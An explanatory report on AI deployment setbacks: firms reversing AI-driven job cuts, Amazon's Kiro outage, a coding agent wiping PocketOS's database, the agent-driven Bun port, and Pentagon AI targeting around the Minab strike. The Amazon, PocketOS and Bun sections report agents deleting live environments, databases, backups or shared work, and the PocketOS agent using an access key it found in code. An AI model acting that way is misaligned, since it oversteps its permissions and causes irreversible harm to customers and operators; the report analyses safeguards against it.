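If a bank cuts too many call-centre jobs because it expects a bot to take the calls, queues grow within weeks. In August 2025 the Commonwealth Bank of Australia cancelled 45 such cuts, which it had announced the month before. The payments company Klarna and the carmaker Ford are weaker examples of firms that replaced people with AI and then wanted them back, although news reports often group them with the bank.

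### Commonwealth Bank's 45 jobs

The Commonwealth Bank of Australia (CBA) introduced a voice bot to handle simple requests so that staff could focus on matters "that need empathy and experience", according to ITPro's *Australia's biggest bank cut staff for AI, then it backtracked*. At the end of July 2025, the bank said the bot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week and that it no longer needed 45 customer service roles. *CBA backs down on AI-induced job cuts* (Campbell, 2025) puts the total at 90 job cuts, including those 45.

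Even if the claimed fall of 2,000 calls a week was real, it does not obviously justify cutting 45 jobs, because it comes to only about 44 calls a week per job. Those calls would have to last about 38 minutes each to occupy someone who spends 28 hours a week on the phone. At a more typical eight minutes a call, nine or ten people could handle all 2,000 calls. The bank may have expected calls to keep falling, or counted other work that the bot would take over.

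Staff disputed the bank's claim that calls had fallen. The Finance Sector Union's *CBA backflips on customer service job cuts, admits they got it wrong* reports that union members called the claim "an outright lie". They said that calls were rising and that the bank was offering overtime and telling team leaders to answer phones. The union said the bank would not disclose its call figures, and took the dispute to the Fair Work Commission, Australia's workplace tribunal.

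By 21 August the bank had reversed its decision. It told Information Age that its assessment "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations" and that the roles were not redundant. The union said managers admitted they had not properly considered that the rise in calls would last for months. The bank apologised and let the 45 workers stay, move to another job or take redundancy. Kathryn Sullivan, who had worked there for 25 years and had helped test the bot's responses, chose not to return.

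Quartz reports that the bot couldn't handle the workload and caused a surge in calls, which neither the bank nor the union said in its public statements. The bot may have taken 2,000 calls a week while the total grew for some other reason, in which case the bank's mistake was to plan its staffing around a quiet period. Either way, the bank decided to cut jobs before it knew how much work the staff would still have to do. It is also unclear whether the bot used a language model. The bank had been testing a generative AI chatbot called Hey CommBank since late 2024, but ITPro calls the bot behind the job cuts Bumblebee.

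### Why removing half the calls does not remove half the work

A voice bot can give a caller an account balance, but a widow who wants to close her late husband's account will usually need a person. Automation therefore tends to remove the short calls first. This raises the average handling time, which is the time staff spend on each call, so a manager who calculates the savings from the old average will overestimate them.

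A hypothetical call centre receives 10,000 calls a week. Of these, 8,000 are easy and take 4 minutes each, and 2,000 are hard and take 24 minutes each. The calls take 80,000 minutes in total, an average of 8 minutes each. If each member of staff can spend 1,600 minutes a week on calls, the centre needs 50 people.

A bot now resolves 5,000 of the easy calls. The manager sees that half the calls have gone and cuts half the staff. But those calls took only 4 minutes each, so the bot has saved 20,000 minutes, a quarter of the work. The other 5,000 calls take 12 minutes on average, and the centre needs 38 people to answer them. In the second-to-last row of the table, one in ten of the callers the bot seemed to have helped rings back and needs an average-length call with a person. In the last row, the number of customers who call also rises by 10%.

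| Situation | Calls reaching staff | Average minutes per call | Total minutes | Staff needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the bot | 10,000 | 8 | 80,000 | 50 |
| What the manager expects | 5,000 | 8 | 40,000 | 25 |
| Bot resolves 5,000 easy calls | 5,000 | 12 | 60,000 | 38 |
| One in ten of those callers rings back | 5,500 | 12 | 66,000 | 42 |
| Total demand also rises by 10% | 6,050 | 12 | 72,600 | 46 |

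In general, suppose the bot resolves a share *b* of all calls, all of them easy. If an easy call takes *e* minutes and the average call used to take *m*, the manager expects to save a share *b* of staff time but saves only *b* × *e*/*m*. In the example, that is 0.5 × 4/8, or 25%. The calls left for staff take an average of (*m* − *be*)/(1 − *b*) minutes, or 12 minutes in the example.

The bot in this example is still worth having because it does the work of 12 people, but cutting 25 leaves a shortage. The remaining staff can cover 40,000 of the 60,000 minutes, so the manager must cover the rest with overtime or by putting supervisors on the phones, as the union said Commonwealth Bank was doing. Without the bank's handling times, outsiders cannot tell how much of its shortage came from harder calls and how much from more calls.

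A company can avoid the error by sorting past calls by type and adding up the minutes staff used to spend on the ones the bot now resolves. ITPro advises companies simply to wait a few months before starting redundancies.

The same arithmetic applies outside call centres. Quartz reports that an AI system at IBM handled about 94% of requests to the human resources department. Some of the remaining 6% involved ethical judgment. If each of these remaining requests takes ten times as long as an ordinary one, together they account for about 39% of the original work. Quartz counts IBM among the companies that reversed AI-driven cuts, partly because it plans to triple its entry-level hiring in the US in 2026. But IBM's head of human resources justified the hiring by the need to train future senior staff, which is a different problem from an AI system being unable to do the work.

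### Klarna still gives most of its chats to AI

Klarna, a Swedish company that lets shoppers pay later, launched an assistant built on OpenAI's technology in early 2024. After a month it announced that the assistant had held 2.3 million conversations, two-thirds of its customer service chats, and was doing the work of 700 full-time agents, according to FF News' *Klarna AI assistant handles two-thirds of customer service chats*. Klarna said customers were as satisfied as with human agents, made 25% fewer repeat inquiries, and resolved their problems in under 2 minutes instead of 11. It expected profit to improve by $40 million that year, Fortune (2024) reported.

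If 700 people shared 2.3 million chats a month, each would handle more than 150 per working day, or one every three minutes. Yet Klarna said that customers used to need 11 minutes. Human agents may have handled several chats at once, or the assistant may have taken mostly short, simple ones. If the assistant's chats were simpler, part of the drop from 11 minutes to 2 came from comparing easy chats with the old mix of easy and hard ones.

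By August 2024 Klarna said it had reduced its workforce by hundreds of jobs and expected to reduce it further, according to Reuters' *Sweden's Klarna says AI chatbots help shrink headcount* (2024). The following year it began recruiting human customer service staff again. Its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, acknowledged to Bloomberg that the company had relied too heavily on a chatbot to cut costs, according to Bussewitz's *What to consider if a company that made AI-related job cuts* (2026).

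Siemiatkowski disputed the many reports that treated the new hiring as a retreat from AI. According to OODA Loop, he said that the assistant still handled about 1.3 million errands a month and that Klarna was giving AI more work. The new staff were for "higher-end conversations" that Klarna had previously outsourced. ITPro describes a plan for two levels of service, with AI for basic support and people for customers who choose a premium option. The assistant had clear limits when Klarna first tried it, such as being unable to tell customers why the company had refused them a service.

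In November 2025 Siemiatkowski said the assistant was doing the work of more than 853 agents, up from 700 at the start of the year, and had saved $60 million. Kate Leggett, an analyst at Forrester, told Customer Experience Dive (2025) that Klarna had "overpivoted" to AI. Both can be right, because a company can save money overall and still cut its human service too far.

Klarna did not reverse its wider staff reductions either. It reported in early 2026 that headcount had fallen by 49% since the end of 2022 while revenue had grown by 104%. The assistant accounts for at most part of that fall, because it launched more than a year after the period began. Some of the agents whose work it took over worked for contractors, so Klarna's headcount probably never included them.

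### Ford's engineers and the tools that disappointed

Ford became the best-known example of an AI reversal in June 2026, though its case may not have involved language models. The company said it had hired 350 veteran engineers, nicknamed "gray beards", over three years to train younger colleagues and reprogram AI tools that were not working well enough. Charles Poon, who runs vehicle hardware engineering, admitted that Ford had mistakenly thought giving AI the design requirements would be enough to produce a high-quality product. Kumar Galhotra, the chief operating officer, said Ford had come to rely "more and more on automated quality systems" without getting the results it wanted. Both remarks appear in SupplyChainBrain's *Ford’s AI Hiccups Lead Carmaker to Rehire ‘Gray Beard’ Engineers*, which carries Bloomberg's report.

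The executives spoke of automation, machine learning and AI in general. Ford's best-documented quality tool uses phone cameras to photograph parts on the assembly line. A model trained on pictures of good and bad assemblies then returns a pass or a fail (WardsAuto, 2026). The tool uses computer vision and produces no text. It seems to work. In 150 million inspections, it flagged 400,000 problems that Ford thinks a worker might have missed, about one in every 375 inspections.

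The tools that disappointed Ford were probably used earlier in the process than the phone-camera system. Ford began hiring the engineers around mid-2023, and MVPro Media dates the introduction of the cameras to early 2024. The engineers review designs before they reach a factory, while the cameras check whether workers have assembled the parts correctly and cannot detect a poor design. The software that took in written design requirements could well have included a language model, but Ford's public statements do not establish that it did. The case is therefore evidence that a company can automate too early, but it should not count as a language model failure.

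It is also unclear whether AI replaced the engineers in the first place. An entry in the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development's database of AI incidents, *Ford Rehires Veteran Engineers After AI Quality Control Failures Lead to Recalls* (2026), includes an AI-generated summary that says Ford "replaced experienced engineers" with AI systems. Ford has not said that. According to The Next Web's *Ford had to rehire 350 engineers* (2026), Poon said that experienced people had left before passing their knowledge on to the tools, but was vague about why they left. Ford had shed about 5,300 salaried jobs since 2020. Ford later told Rosenholtz, in *Ford Brings Back Veteran Engineers After AI Falls Short*, that it had added the specialists "through internal promotions or new talent", so some of them had never left.

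Ford's quality did improve, from 193 problems per 100 vehicles to 152 in the 2026 survey by the research firm JD Power, which counts problems in the first 90 days of ownership. Ford rose from tenth to first among mainstream brands. A company representative said AI had been very important to these gains "in tandem with deep technical expertise" (Rogelberg, 2026, *Ford on why it hired 350 ‘gray beard’ engineers*). The camera system now runs in 33 plants.

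Other changes make it impossible to say how much either contributed. Ford (2026) also credits a merger of its engineering and manufacturing departments, earlier work with suppliers and far more software testing, and says it replaced about two-thirds of the senior leaders in those areas. It attributes its largest improvement, in infotainment, to better software. Meanwhile, Ford had issued 51 recalls by late June 2026, covering more than 11 million vehicles. Galhotra calls recalls a lagging indicator, which is reasonable because many involve older cars, but this also means the long-term results are not yet known.

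Ford has continued to use AI to find faults since then. In August, Poon described a tool that compares hundreds of complicated traces from engine tests and picks out the one that looks slightly different (Ghacham, 2026, *I'm Ford's VP of Vehicle Hardware Engineering*). A person would struggle to do this, but judging whether an unfamiliar design will fail after ten years depends more on experience.

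### What the rehiring surveys measured

Three well-known companies are not enough to establish how often employers reverse AI-related cuts. Bussewitz writes that the frequency is hard to know, partly because companies seldom advertise a reversal. Lucy Beaumont of SHL, which sells recruitment tests, told her that reversals were now happening "in real time" but gave no figure.

The survey figures in the table come from TechSpot's *The AI boomerang effect* (2026), Canadian HR Reporter's *'AI correction hires' on the rise as Canadian employers reverse course*, HRD's *Businesses rush to rehire staff after regretted AI-driven cuts* and Gartner (2026), a research and advisory firm.

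| Sponsor | Who answered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Robert Half, US | 2,000 hiring managers | About 29% had restored jobs cut after adopting AI |
| Robert Half, Canada | 1,365 hiring managers | Of those who had cut jobs after adopting AI, 34% had restored the same or similar ones |
| Careerminds, February 2026 | 600 HR professionals who had made layoffs in the past year | Of organisations with AI-led layoffs, 33% had refilled between a quarter and half of the jobs, and 36% had refilled more than half |
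| Orgvue, 2025 | Over 1,000 senior business leaders | 39% had cut jobs because of AI, and 55% of those thought it was the wrong decision |
| Gartner, October 2025 | 321 customer service leaders | 20% had cut staff because of AI |

It is unclear whether the American figure of 29% is a share of all employers or only of those that cut jobs. Robert Half's *The AI hiring paradox* says that "3 in 10 employers" eliminated positions after implementing AI and later added them back, which sounds like a share of all employers. The Canadian figure covers only managers who had cut jobs. Suppose 39% of employers have made such cuts, as in Orgvue's survey. If 29% of all employers restored some jobs, that is about three-quarters of those that made cuts. If the 29% covers only employers that made cuts, about 11% of all employers restored some jobs.

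The Careerminds result is also hard to reconcile with the Canadian one. About 68% of organisations in the Careerminds survey had already refilled at least a quarter of the lost jobs, twice the share of Canadian managers who had restored any. The results evidently depend heavily on the wording of the question and the choice of respondents. Orgvue asked about regret, which may not lead to rehiring.

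Most of these sponsors also have something to sell. Robert Half is paid to find staff for employers, so it benefits when they believe AI cannot replace people. Careerminds sells support for laid-off workers, and Orgvue sells workforce planning software. Robert Half says it designed its own surveys but had an independent research firm conduct them. Using an outside firm makes it less likely that anyone altered the answers, but the questions could still be leading. Klarna has the opposite incentive, because investors like to hear that AI is saving money.

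Employment records avoid the problem of leading questions. Visier, which sells workforce software, examined data on 2.4 million employees at 142 companies and found that rehiring was increasing. The records don't show whether AI had anything to do with the original departures. Andrea Derler of Visier told Axios, in *"Boomerang" hires suggest AI layoffs aren't sticking* (2025), that AI can be a "very convenient explanation for layoffs".

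Others share her suspicion. In a Resume.org survey of 1,000 hiring managers, 59% said they emphasise AI when explaining layoffs or hiring freezes because it "plays better with stakeholders" than financial problems, according to NJBIA, a New Jersey business association. Fortune (2025) reported that ManpowerGroup, a large staffing agency, attributed more job losses to weak demand and mismatched skills than to AI. Yet employers increasingly cite AI. Quartz reports that it was the stated reason for 38,579 announced US job cuts in May 2026, about 40% of that month's total. If a company cut jobs to save money and blamed AI, its decision to hire again when business improves is not evidence of how well the AI worked.

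The Canadian answers suggest a mixture of causes. According to HRD's *How can employers gain trust of workers rehired after AI layoffs?*, 38% of managers who had restored jobs cited higher business demand, and the same share cited an unexpected need for human oversight. Managers could give several reasons, and 36% said that AI could not replace the knowledge that came with the job, while 33% reported burnout or strain among the remaining staff, which might be expected if the bots had taken the easy work. Higher demand does not explain why AI could not replace that knowledge, so at least some of the reversals probably reflected the limits of the tools.

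In an often-repeated forecast, Gartner expects that by 2027 half of the companies that attributed job cuts to AI will hire people for similar work under different job titles. Only 20% of the service leaders in its own survey had made such cuts, so if the forecast held for them, about one in ten of those surveyed would reverse a cut. Forrester also expects employers to reverse half of AI-attributed layoffs, but to bring many of the jobs back offshore or at much lower pay, according to The Next Web's *Employers are quietly rehiring the people AI replaced*. An employer could then keep much of its savings even though the AI had failed to do the work.

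## Amazon's outages and AI coding tools

An AI agent that can change live computer systems can take a whole service offline. Amazon's own agent reportedly did this in December 2025 at Amazon Web Services (AWS), the division that rents computing power to other companies. In March 2026 Amazon's online shop had several far more costly outages, in which AI played a smaller and less certain part. Press coverage has sometimes exaggerated the December outage. For instance, Tech Brew's *A vibe check for AI coding* reported that the agent took down AWS for 13 hours, although only one service failed.

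### The December outage

AWS launched the coding agent Kiro in July 2025. In mid-December, engineers let it change Cost Explorer, which shows customers what they are spending on AWS, and the service went down for 13 hours. This account comes from four people who spoke to the Financial Times for *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*. They said Kiro had decided to "delete and recreate the environment". "Environment" usually means the servers, settings and connections a program runs on.

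Amazon published a rebuttal the next day, in February 2026. It blamed "user error", specifically "misconfigured access controls", and said the same thing could happen with any developer tool or a manual action. A spokesperson told The Stack that the engineer had been using a role "with broader permissions than expected", and that Kiro requests authorisation by default before it acts.

These accounts disagree more about which cause to blame than about what happened. Amazon does not deny in its rebuttal that Kiro deleted the environment. The deletion required both Kiro's broad permissions and its poor choice of repair. A person with the same role could have made the same mistake. But Brent Ellis, an analyst at Forrester, told Tech Brew that human operators act with an understanding of the wider system, whereas an AI will use whatever it has access to to reach its goal.

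Amazon has not made clear whether the engineer approved a request for authorisation from Kiro or someone had configured Kiro to act without requesting authorisation. In the first case a human check failed, perhaps through automation bias, and in the second there was no check. Amazon's internal review of the outage presumably has the answer.

The Financial Times also reported an earlier disruption involving another Amazon tool, Q Developer. Amazon first told the newspaper that "both instances" were user error and that the earlier one had not affected a "customer facing AWS service". In its later rebuttal, Amazon called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". Both statements could be true if the earlier incident disrupted only an internal system.

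The harm in December was small. Amazon received no customer inquiries about the outage and said in its rebuttal that it affected one of 39 regions worldwide. The company told The Decoder, in *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, that this was one of the two AWS regions in mainland China. Two months earlier, a 15-hour AWS outage had knocked ChatGPT and many other services offline, which Amazon blamed on a bug in automation software, according to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*. Serious cloud outages can clearly happen without language models. The December case is more useful as a warning, and a senior AWS employee described the two AI incidents to the Financial Times as "small but entirely foreseeable".

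### The shop's outages in March

Amazon's shop had four high-severity incidents in one week, according to *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026). On 2 March, customers saw the wrong delivery times at checkout. The Safety Mag's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages* reports that this fault led to about 1.6 million errors and 120,000 lost orders. For six hours on 5 March, shoppers could not check out, see prices or open their accounts. The news page of Kotak Neo, an Indian broker, reports 6.3 million lost orders that day, but this figure needs better confirmation. Amazon attributed the 5 March outage to "a software code deployment" (Rogelberg, 2026, *‘Proceed with caution’*).

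Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president responsible for the shop's systems, devoted part of a weekly meeting on 10 March to the outages. The Financial Times obtained the briefing note, which described a "trend of incidents" with a "high blast radius" (engineers' slang for widespread damage) and listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors. According to Tom's Hardware, the note also mentioned generative AI tools "for which best practices and safeguards are not yet fully established". Someone deleted the reference to AI-assisted changes before the meeting. Nobody has published evidence showing whether the deletion corrected a mistake or avoided embarrassment.

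Amazon replied that only one of the recent incidents involved AI tools and that none involved AI-written code. In that case, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had "inferred from an outdated internal wiki". Amazon added that the Financial Times had already corrected some of its claims.

Much of the apparent contradiction arises because the note described a pattern going back to the third quarter of 2025, while Amazon was talking about one week in March. The term "AI-assisted change" also covers a change that an engineer makes on an AI tool's advice, even if the tool wrote no code. So the original note could be right about the longer trend and Amazon right about the week. The harm is hard to estimate because Amazon's statement does not identify which incident involved AI, and the reported losses on 2 March and 5 March differ about fiftyfold.

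Amazon went further and described the cause of the AI-related incident as "unrelated to AI", because its systems had let one team's error spread more widely than it should have. Amazon was frank about the fault in its systems, but "unrelated to AI" is hard to accept because the engineer was acting on wrong advice from an AI tool. Still, a stronger model might not have helped, just as it would not help a government chatbot that retrieves an outdated page. The remedy is to keep the pages the tool uses current, or to have the tool show the engineer which page it used and when someone last revised it.

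Amazon and the Financial Times also disagree about what Amazon did next. According to the Financial Times, Treadwell told staff that junior and mid-level engineers would need a more senior engineer to sign off on AI-assisted changes. Amazon says it introduced no such requirement. Wharton's *Governing AI Agents* nevertheless treats additional senior reviews as fact.

Both sides could be partly right. NDTV, citing Business Insider, later described a 90-day "code safety reset" covering 335 critical systems, in which engineers must document each change and get two reviews before deploying it. If the report is accurate, the rule applies to any change to those systems, whether or not the engineer used AI, so it could have increased scrutiny of AI-assisted changes without being a rule about AI. It would also be easier to enforce than a rule about AI, because a reviewer can see which system a change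 affects but may not know whether a chatbot suggested it.

### How a reasonable action becomes an outage

Amazon has not published the commands from the December outage, but a hypothetical case shows how such an outage can happen. An engineer asks an agent to fix a page that displays costs in the wrong currency. The agent finds that the environment's settings no longer match the template engineers used to build it, and proposes deleting and rebuilding the environment. On a test copy, this is a standard repair that wastes a few minutes at worst.

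The agent works with the engineer's permissions, which include the right to delete live systems. Employees told the Financial Times that Amazon treated its AI tools as an extension of the person operating them, with the same permissions. Companies often give staff more access than they need, and this causes few problems as long as people rarely use the extra access. But an agent looking for a fix may try any command its permissions allow.

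Next, the agent requests authorisation. The engineer has approved a dozen harmless requests that morning and approves this one too. AWS would normally have required approval from a second person, who might have asked whether customers were using the environment, but the engineers in the two incidents the Financial Times described did not need that approval.

Every customer in the region turns out to share the environment, so deleting it cuts them all off. The engineer may notice within a minute, but the deletion takes only seconds and is already finished. Staff then need most of a day to start new servers, restore the data, reconnect other programs and test the result before customers can return.

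A simple formula shows how much each link contributes. If a company makes *n* changes a month, a share *p* of them would cause an outage, reviewers stop a share *c* of those, and each remaining outage reaches a share *r* of customers for *h* hours, then the average customer loses

*n* × *p* × (1 − *c*) × *r* × *h* hours a month.

Suppose engineers make 1,000 changes a month, of which 1 in 200 is harmful. If reviewers stop 80% of the harmful changes and each of the rest causes a three-hour outage for a tenth of customers, the average customer loses 18 minutes of service a month. If agents let the same engineers make 3,000 changes a month with the same error rate, the loss rises to 54 minutes. If the busier reviewers then stop only 60% of harmful changes, it reaches 108 minutes.

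In its defence, Amazon told the Financial Times that it had no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools. Holger Mueller of Constellation Research told Tech Brew that AI code should be judged against the human error rate. Both remarks concern the error rate per change. If AI tools greatly increase the number of changes, outages can become more frequent even though each change is as safe as before.

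Limiting the damage from each change also reduces the loss. With the same 3,000 changes and tired reviewers, the loss in the formula falls to 36 seconds if the company tries each change on 1% of customers first and can reverse it in ten minutes. Engineers can release new code gradually in this way, but they can't do the same when deleting something that all customers share.

After December, AWS introduced staff training and "mandatory peer review for production access". The Stack points out that Amazon did not define "peer". The phrase could mean that a colleague has to approve either who gets access to live systems or each change. The reported measures at Amazon's online shop also included automated reliability checks.

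| Weak link | Measure that addresses it | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Outdated advice | Updated internal guidance | Another page goes out of date |
| Broad permissions | Peer review, if it covers who gets access | The agent finds another way in |
| No second approval | Peer review, if it covers each change; two reviews for critical shop systems (reported) | Reviewers approve without reading closely |
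| Unchecked changes | Automated reliability checks (reported) | Nobody wrote a check for that error |
| Shared infrastructure | None described in Amazon's two statements | One error reaches many customers |
| Slow recovery | None described in Amazon's two statements | Staff need hours to repair a deletion |

Narrower permissions are probably the strongest safeguard against an outage like December's, because they don't depend on anyone noticing the mistake. With them, Kiro would have got an error message when it tried to delete the environment. In LeadDev's *High-profile AWS outages highlight the risks of AI agents* (2026), Kashif Nazir of the software company Cloudhouse worries less about insecure AI code than about "agents being handed permissions no one properly thought through".

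Quinn (2026) objects in *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)* that peer review needs the people Amazon has been laying off. Amazon cut about 14,000 corporate jobs in October 2025 and 16,000 in January 2026. Roytburg notes that the October cuts fell mostly on middle managers, so the totals don't show how many qualified reviewers left. Quinn, who advises companies on their AWS bills, criticizes Amazon for defending its tools by blaming its engineers. He does not think its outages are unusually frequent or severe.

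### The 80% target

Employees told the Financial Times that Amazon wanted 80% of its developers to use AI for coding at least once a week and was closely tracking adoption. The target was mild on its own, since an engineer could probably meet it by asking an assistant to explain a few lines of code, and it did not require anyone to let an agent repair a live system. The newspaper did not link the target to either AWS incident.

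But staff seem to have felt more pressure than one would expect from the number. An internal leaderboard called KiroRank tracked how many tokens (the fragments of text a model reads and writes) each employee used. Amazon said token use would not count in performance reviews, but several employees believed managers watched it anyway, and one described "so much pressure" to use the tools, according to Fortune (2026). Some told 404 Media they had cheated to climb the ranking, one of them after managers complained of too little AI use. Amazon closed the leaderboard on 29 May 2026, as Miami Herald's *Amazon joins Microsoft in sending AI message to employees* reports. The company said it had achieved its goal of encouraging adoption.

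Scoring engineers by how often they use AI tools can make outages more likely because caution doesn't raise their scores. An engineer who reads an agent's plan, finds it risky and does the job by hand scores lower than one who approves the plan. If the plan goes wrong and the engineer who approved it uses the agent to help fix the damage, that engineer's score rises again.

Amazon has since moved away from such measures. *Amazon rewrites its software engineering playbook* (Bishop, 2026) reports that the company revised its guidelines for software engineers in November 2026 to emphasise results for customers over how much AI the engineers use. *One engineer, 50 agents* (Doerrfeld, 2026), an interview with Kiro's head of engineering, Kathy Kam, recommends tracking rollbacks, which are changes that engineers had to reverse. Tracking rollbacks would at least count the kind of mistake that measuring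 token use rewards.

### A deleted database and a successful port

In April 2026, a coding agent wiped the database of a startup called PocketOS in nine seconds (Mallett, 2026, *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database*). The agent ran in the code editor Cursor on Anthropic's Claude Opus. *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds* (Smith, 2026) reports that the agent was doing a routine task when it found an access key in the company's code. It used the key to reach the live database, then deleted the database and its backups.

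At Amazon the engineer's role was too broad, whereas at PocketOS the agent found a key in the code. Restricting an agent's own role does not help much if it can read other people's keys. The deletion took nine seconds, too little time for anyone to intervene, so PocketOS would have needed an approval step before it or a backup that the same key could not reach.

A month later, agents rewrote a large program, Bun, without any comparable loss. Bun runs JavaScript programs and has more than 22 million downloads a month. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, wanted to move it from the programming language Zig to Rust, which automatically rejects many of the memory errors behind Bun's crashes. Sumner estimates in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026) that porting its 535,496 lines would have taken a small team a full year. He did it in 11 days in May 2026, supervising dozens of agents that ran mostly on a pre-release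 version of Claude Fable 5. The model cost $165,000 to run, according to *How is the Bun Rewrite in Rust Going?* (Lockwood, 2026).

Sumner first spent about three hours working out with Claude how to translate common patterns, and had it write the results up as a guide. Then he tried the method on 3 of the 1,448 files. For each file, one agent wrote the Rust version and two others looked for faults. In the main run, reviewing agents saw only the changed code, without the writer's reasoning, and had instructions to assume it was wrong. In one case they caught code that looked plausible and had passed the automatic checks, but would have released the same piece of memory twice.

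The agents also made a mistake much like Kiro's. About two minutes into the full run, several of them began running commands that set aside or discarded unfinished changes. A programmer working alone can normally do this, but the agents were sharing one copy of the project and interfering with each other. Sumner stopped them, banned the commands and split the work across four copies. The same sort of error had taken down Cost Explorer, but here it did little harm because any lost work was only minutes old and the agents could redo it.

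His ban was an instruction with no technical limit to enforce it. As the Replit case showed, an instruction alone would have been a poor safeguard on a live database.

Bun also had an unusually good way to detect errors. Its test suite makes about a million checks of the program's behaviour and doesn't depend on the language Bun is written in, so Sumner could run the old tests on the new code. When the agents finished the first draft, "absolutely none of it worked", and they corrected it until the tests passed. An engineer repairing a live service rarely has such a clear standard. Tests can show whether a rebuilt environment works, but not whether it was safe to delete the old one while customers were using it.

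Meanwhile, users could stay on the Zig version. The first stable Rust release came out on 20 August, about 14 weeks after the port (jarred, ciro and colleagues, *Bun 1.4*, 2026). Sumner had first announced it for 7 July and then missed several more dates, as Piirainen, a frustrated user, documents in *Bun 1.4 Rust rewrite is not looking good*. By late July, the project also had 2,475 code changes from its bot awaiting a decision. So the 11-day figure understates how long it took to get from the agents' code to a release that Bun's developers considered stable.

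Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025 and benefits from the publicity, but outsiders have confirmed that the port works. In *Claude Code uses Bun written in Rust now*, Willison (2026) found the names of 563 Rust files inside his copy of Anthropic's coding tool, so the port was already running on a great many computers in July. The software company Prisma tested the port against memory leaks and connection failures it had suffered with the old version, and adopted it after it handled them all.

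The model was newer than the ones available in December, which may explain part of the success. But it also ran destructive commands in a shared workspace, so the safer set-up clearly mattered. Amazon had a similar success in November 2026, when it released AWS Emulator, which imitates AWS on a developer's computer. Agents wrote all of its code, according to *How we built the agents that built AWS Emulator* (Goldberg, 2026). Here too, developers can compare the program with an existing one, and a bug in the emulator does not take a live service offline.

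Kam says a single engineer on the Kiro team may now have as many as 50 agents running. The team uses an old Amazon distinction between "two-way doors", decisions that are easy to reverse, and "one-way doors", which are hard to undo and get more scrutiny. She applies it to product design, such as how Kiro's memory works. It would be at least as useful for individual commands, because deleting a live environment to fix a trivial fault can be a one-way door. Nobody can read every command from 50 agents, so their permissions would have to require approval only for actions that staff cannot quickly undo. InfoQ's *AWS Open Sources Kiro Crew for Asynchronous Coding Agents* (2026) describes a newer Amazon system in which agents investigate incidents without active supervision. An agent can do that with read-only access and leave the repair to a person.

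## The Pentagon's use of Claude, the Minab school strike and the break with its supplier

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, missiles hit a primary school in the southern Iranian town of Minab and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. In a preliminary assessment, the Pentagon found the United States at fault. US forces were choosing targets with the help of Maven, a system that reportedly included Anthropic's language model Claude. The Pentagon had announced one day before the strike that it would stop using Anthropic's products, after months of argument about other uses of Claude.

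### What Maven does and where people decide

Palantir, a data analysis company, makes the Maven Smart System, which combines radar signals, satellite and drone images, electronic communications and other data into a single picture of the battlefield. It also identifies the unit best placed to strike a target and suggests how to attack and with which munitions. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, gave this description at a Palantir conference in March, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* reports that staff plan a strike by clicking and dragging in one program, which reduces hours or days of work to minutes.

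The oldest part of Maven recognises objects in images. Air Force Times cites Pentagon data, published in 2024, showing that it identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. Its accuracy fell below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility. These figures do not measure Claude, because this part of Maven is computer vision, like the cameras in Ford's factories. The software may have improved since then.

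The Pentagon later began using Claude through Maven to analyse intelligence data, according to BBC News Mundo's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026). A model doing that work might condense dozens of reports about one site into a paragraph. Even if the model doesn't choose targets, its summary could mislead the person who does if it leaves out a crucial report.

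The military says people make the final decision. Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads US Central Command, said his forces used "a variety of advanced AI tools" to help pick targets but insisted that humans had approved the strike, Particle News reports. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reports that Maven helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. That figure does not show how many of the targets the software proposed or how closely anyone checked them.

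### The school in Minab

Counts of the dead differ. Early reports put the number at at least 165, according to OPB's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026). Iranian state media counted 168 children and 14 adults, KEYT reports. A UN mission later reported 157 deaths and found grounds to believe the strike was a war crime, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

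Most accounts agree that US forces hit the school because they believed they were attacking a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. WRTV's *Outdated intelligence blamed for US missile strike* cites a person familiar with the preliminary finding, who said Central Command took the coordinates from outdated Defense Intelligence Agency data. CNN reported that an agency database still labelled the building as military, although it had been a school since at least 2016.

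The military could have caught the mistake. Publicly available information showed a school at the site, and satellite images showed new walls and a separate entrance. But a reviewer would have had to compare new images with old ones to notice the change, and experts told Semafor it was unclear whether anyone had asked for that comparison. The military also missed a note saying that the site was a school, according to The Decoder, citing the Los Angeles Times. Newsweek also reports ignored warnings.

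In September, Bloomberg reported on an internal Pentagon review, citing officials involved in it. Erfan (2026), in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, relays the review's main finding that flawed intelligence, old satellite images, staff cuts and overreliance on AI all contributed to the strike. His headline overstates this by naming only AI. Semafor's sources blamed people instead of AI. Both accounts could be true if officers trusted a system that was repeating an incorrect database entry.

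No public evidence shows that an error by Claude, or by any other language model, caused the strike. Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the site as a target, the most direct link to AI so far. But a program without a language model would make the same recommendation if its database listed a school as a naval base.

The Pentagon has not formally accepted responsibility. President Trump first blamed Iran, then said he was not certain who was to blame and would accept the investigation's results. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike (The Next Web, *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used*, 2026).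 Anthropic cannot see what the Pentagon types into Claude, so his ignorance is plausible. For the same reason, the company cannot investigate a failure of its own model in this setting, and the public depends on the Pentagon's inquiry.

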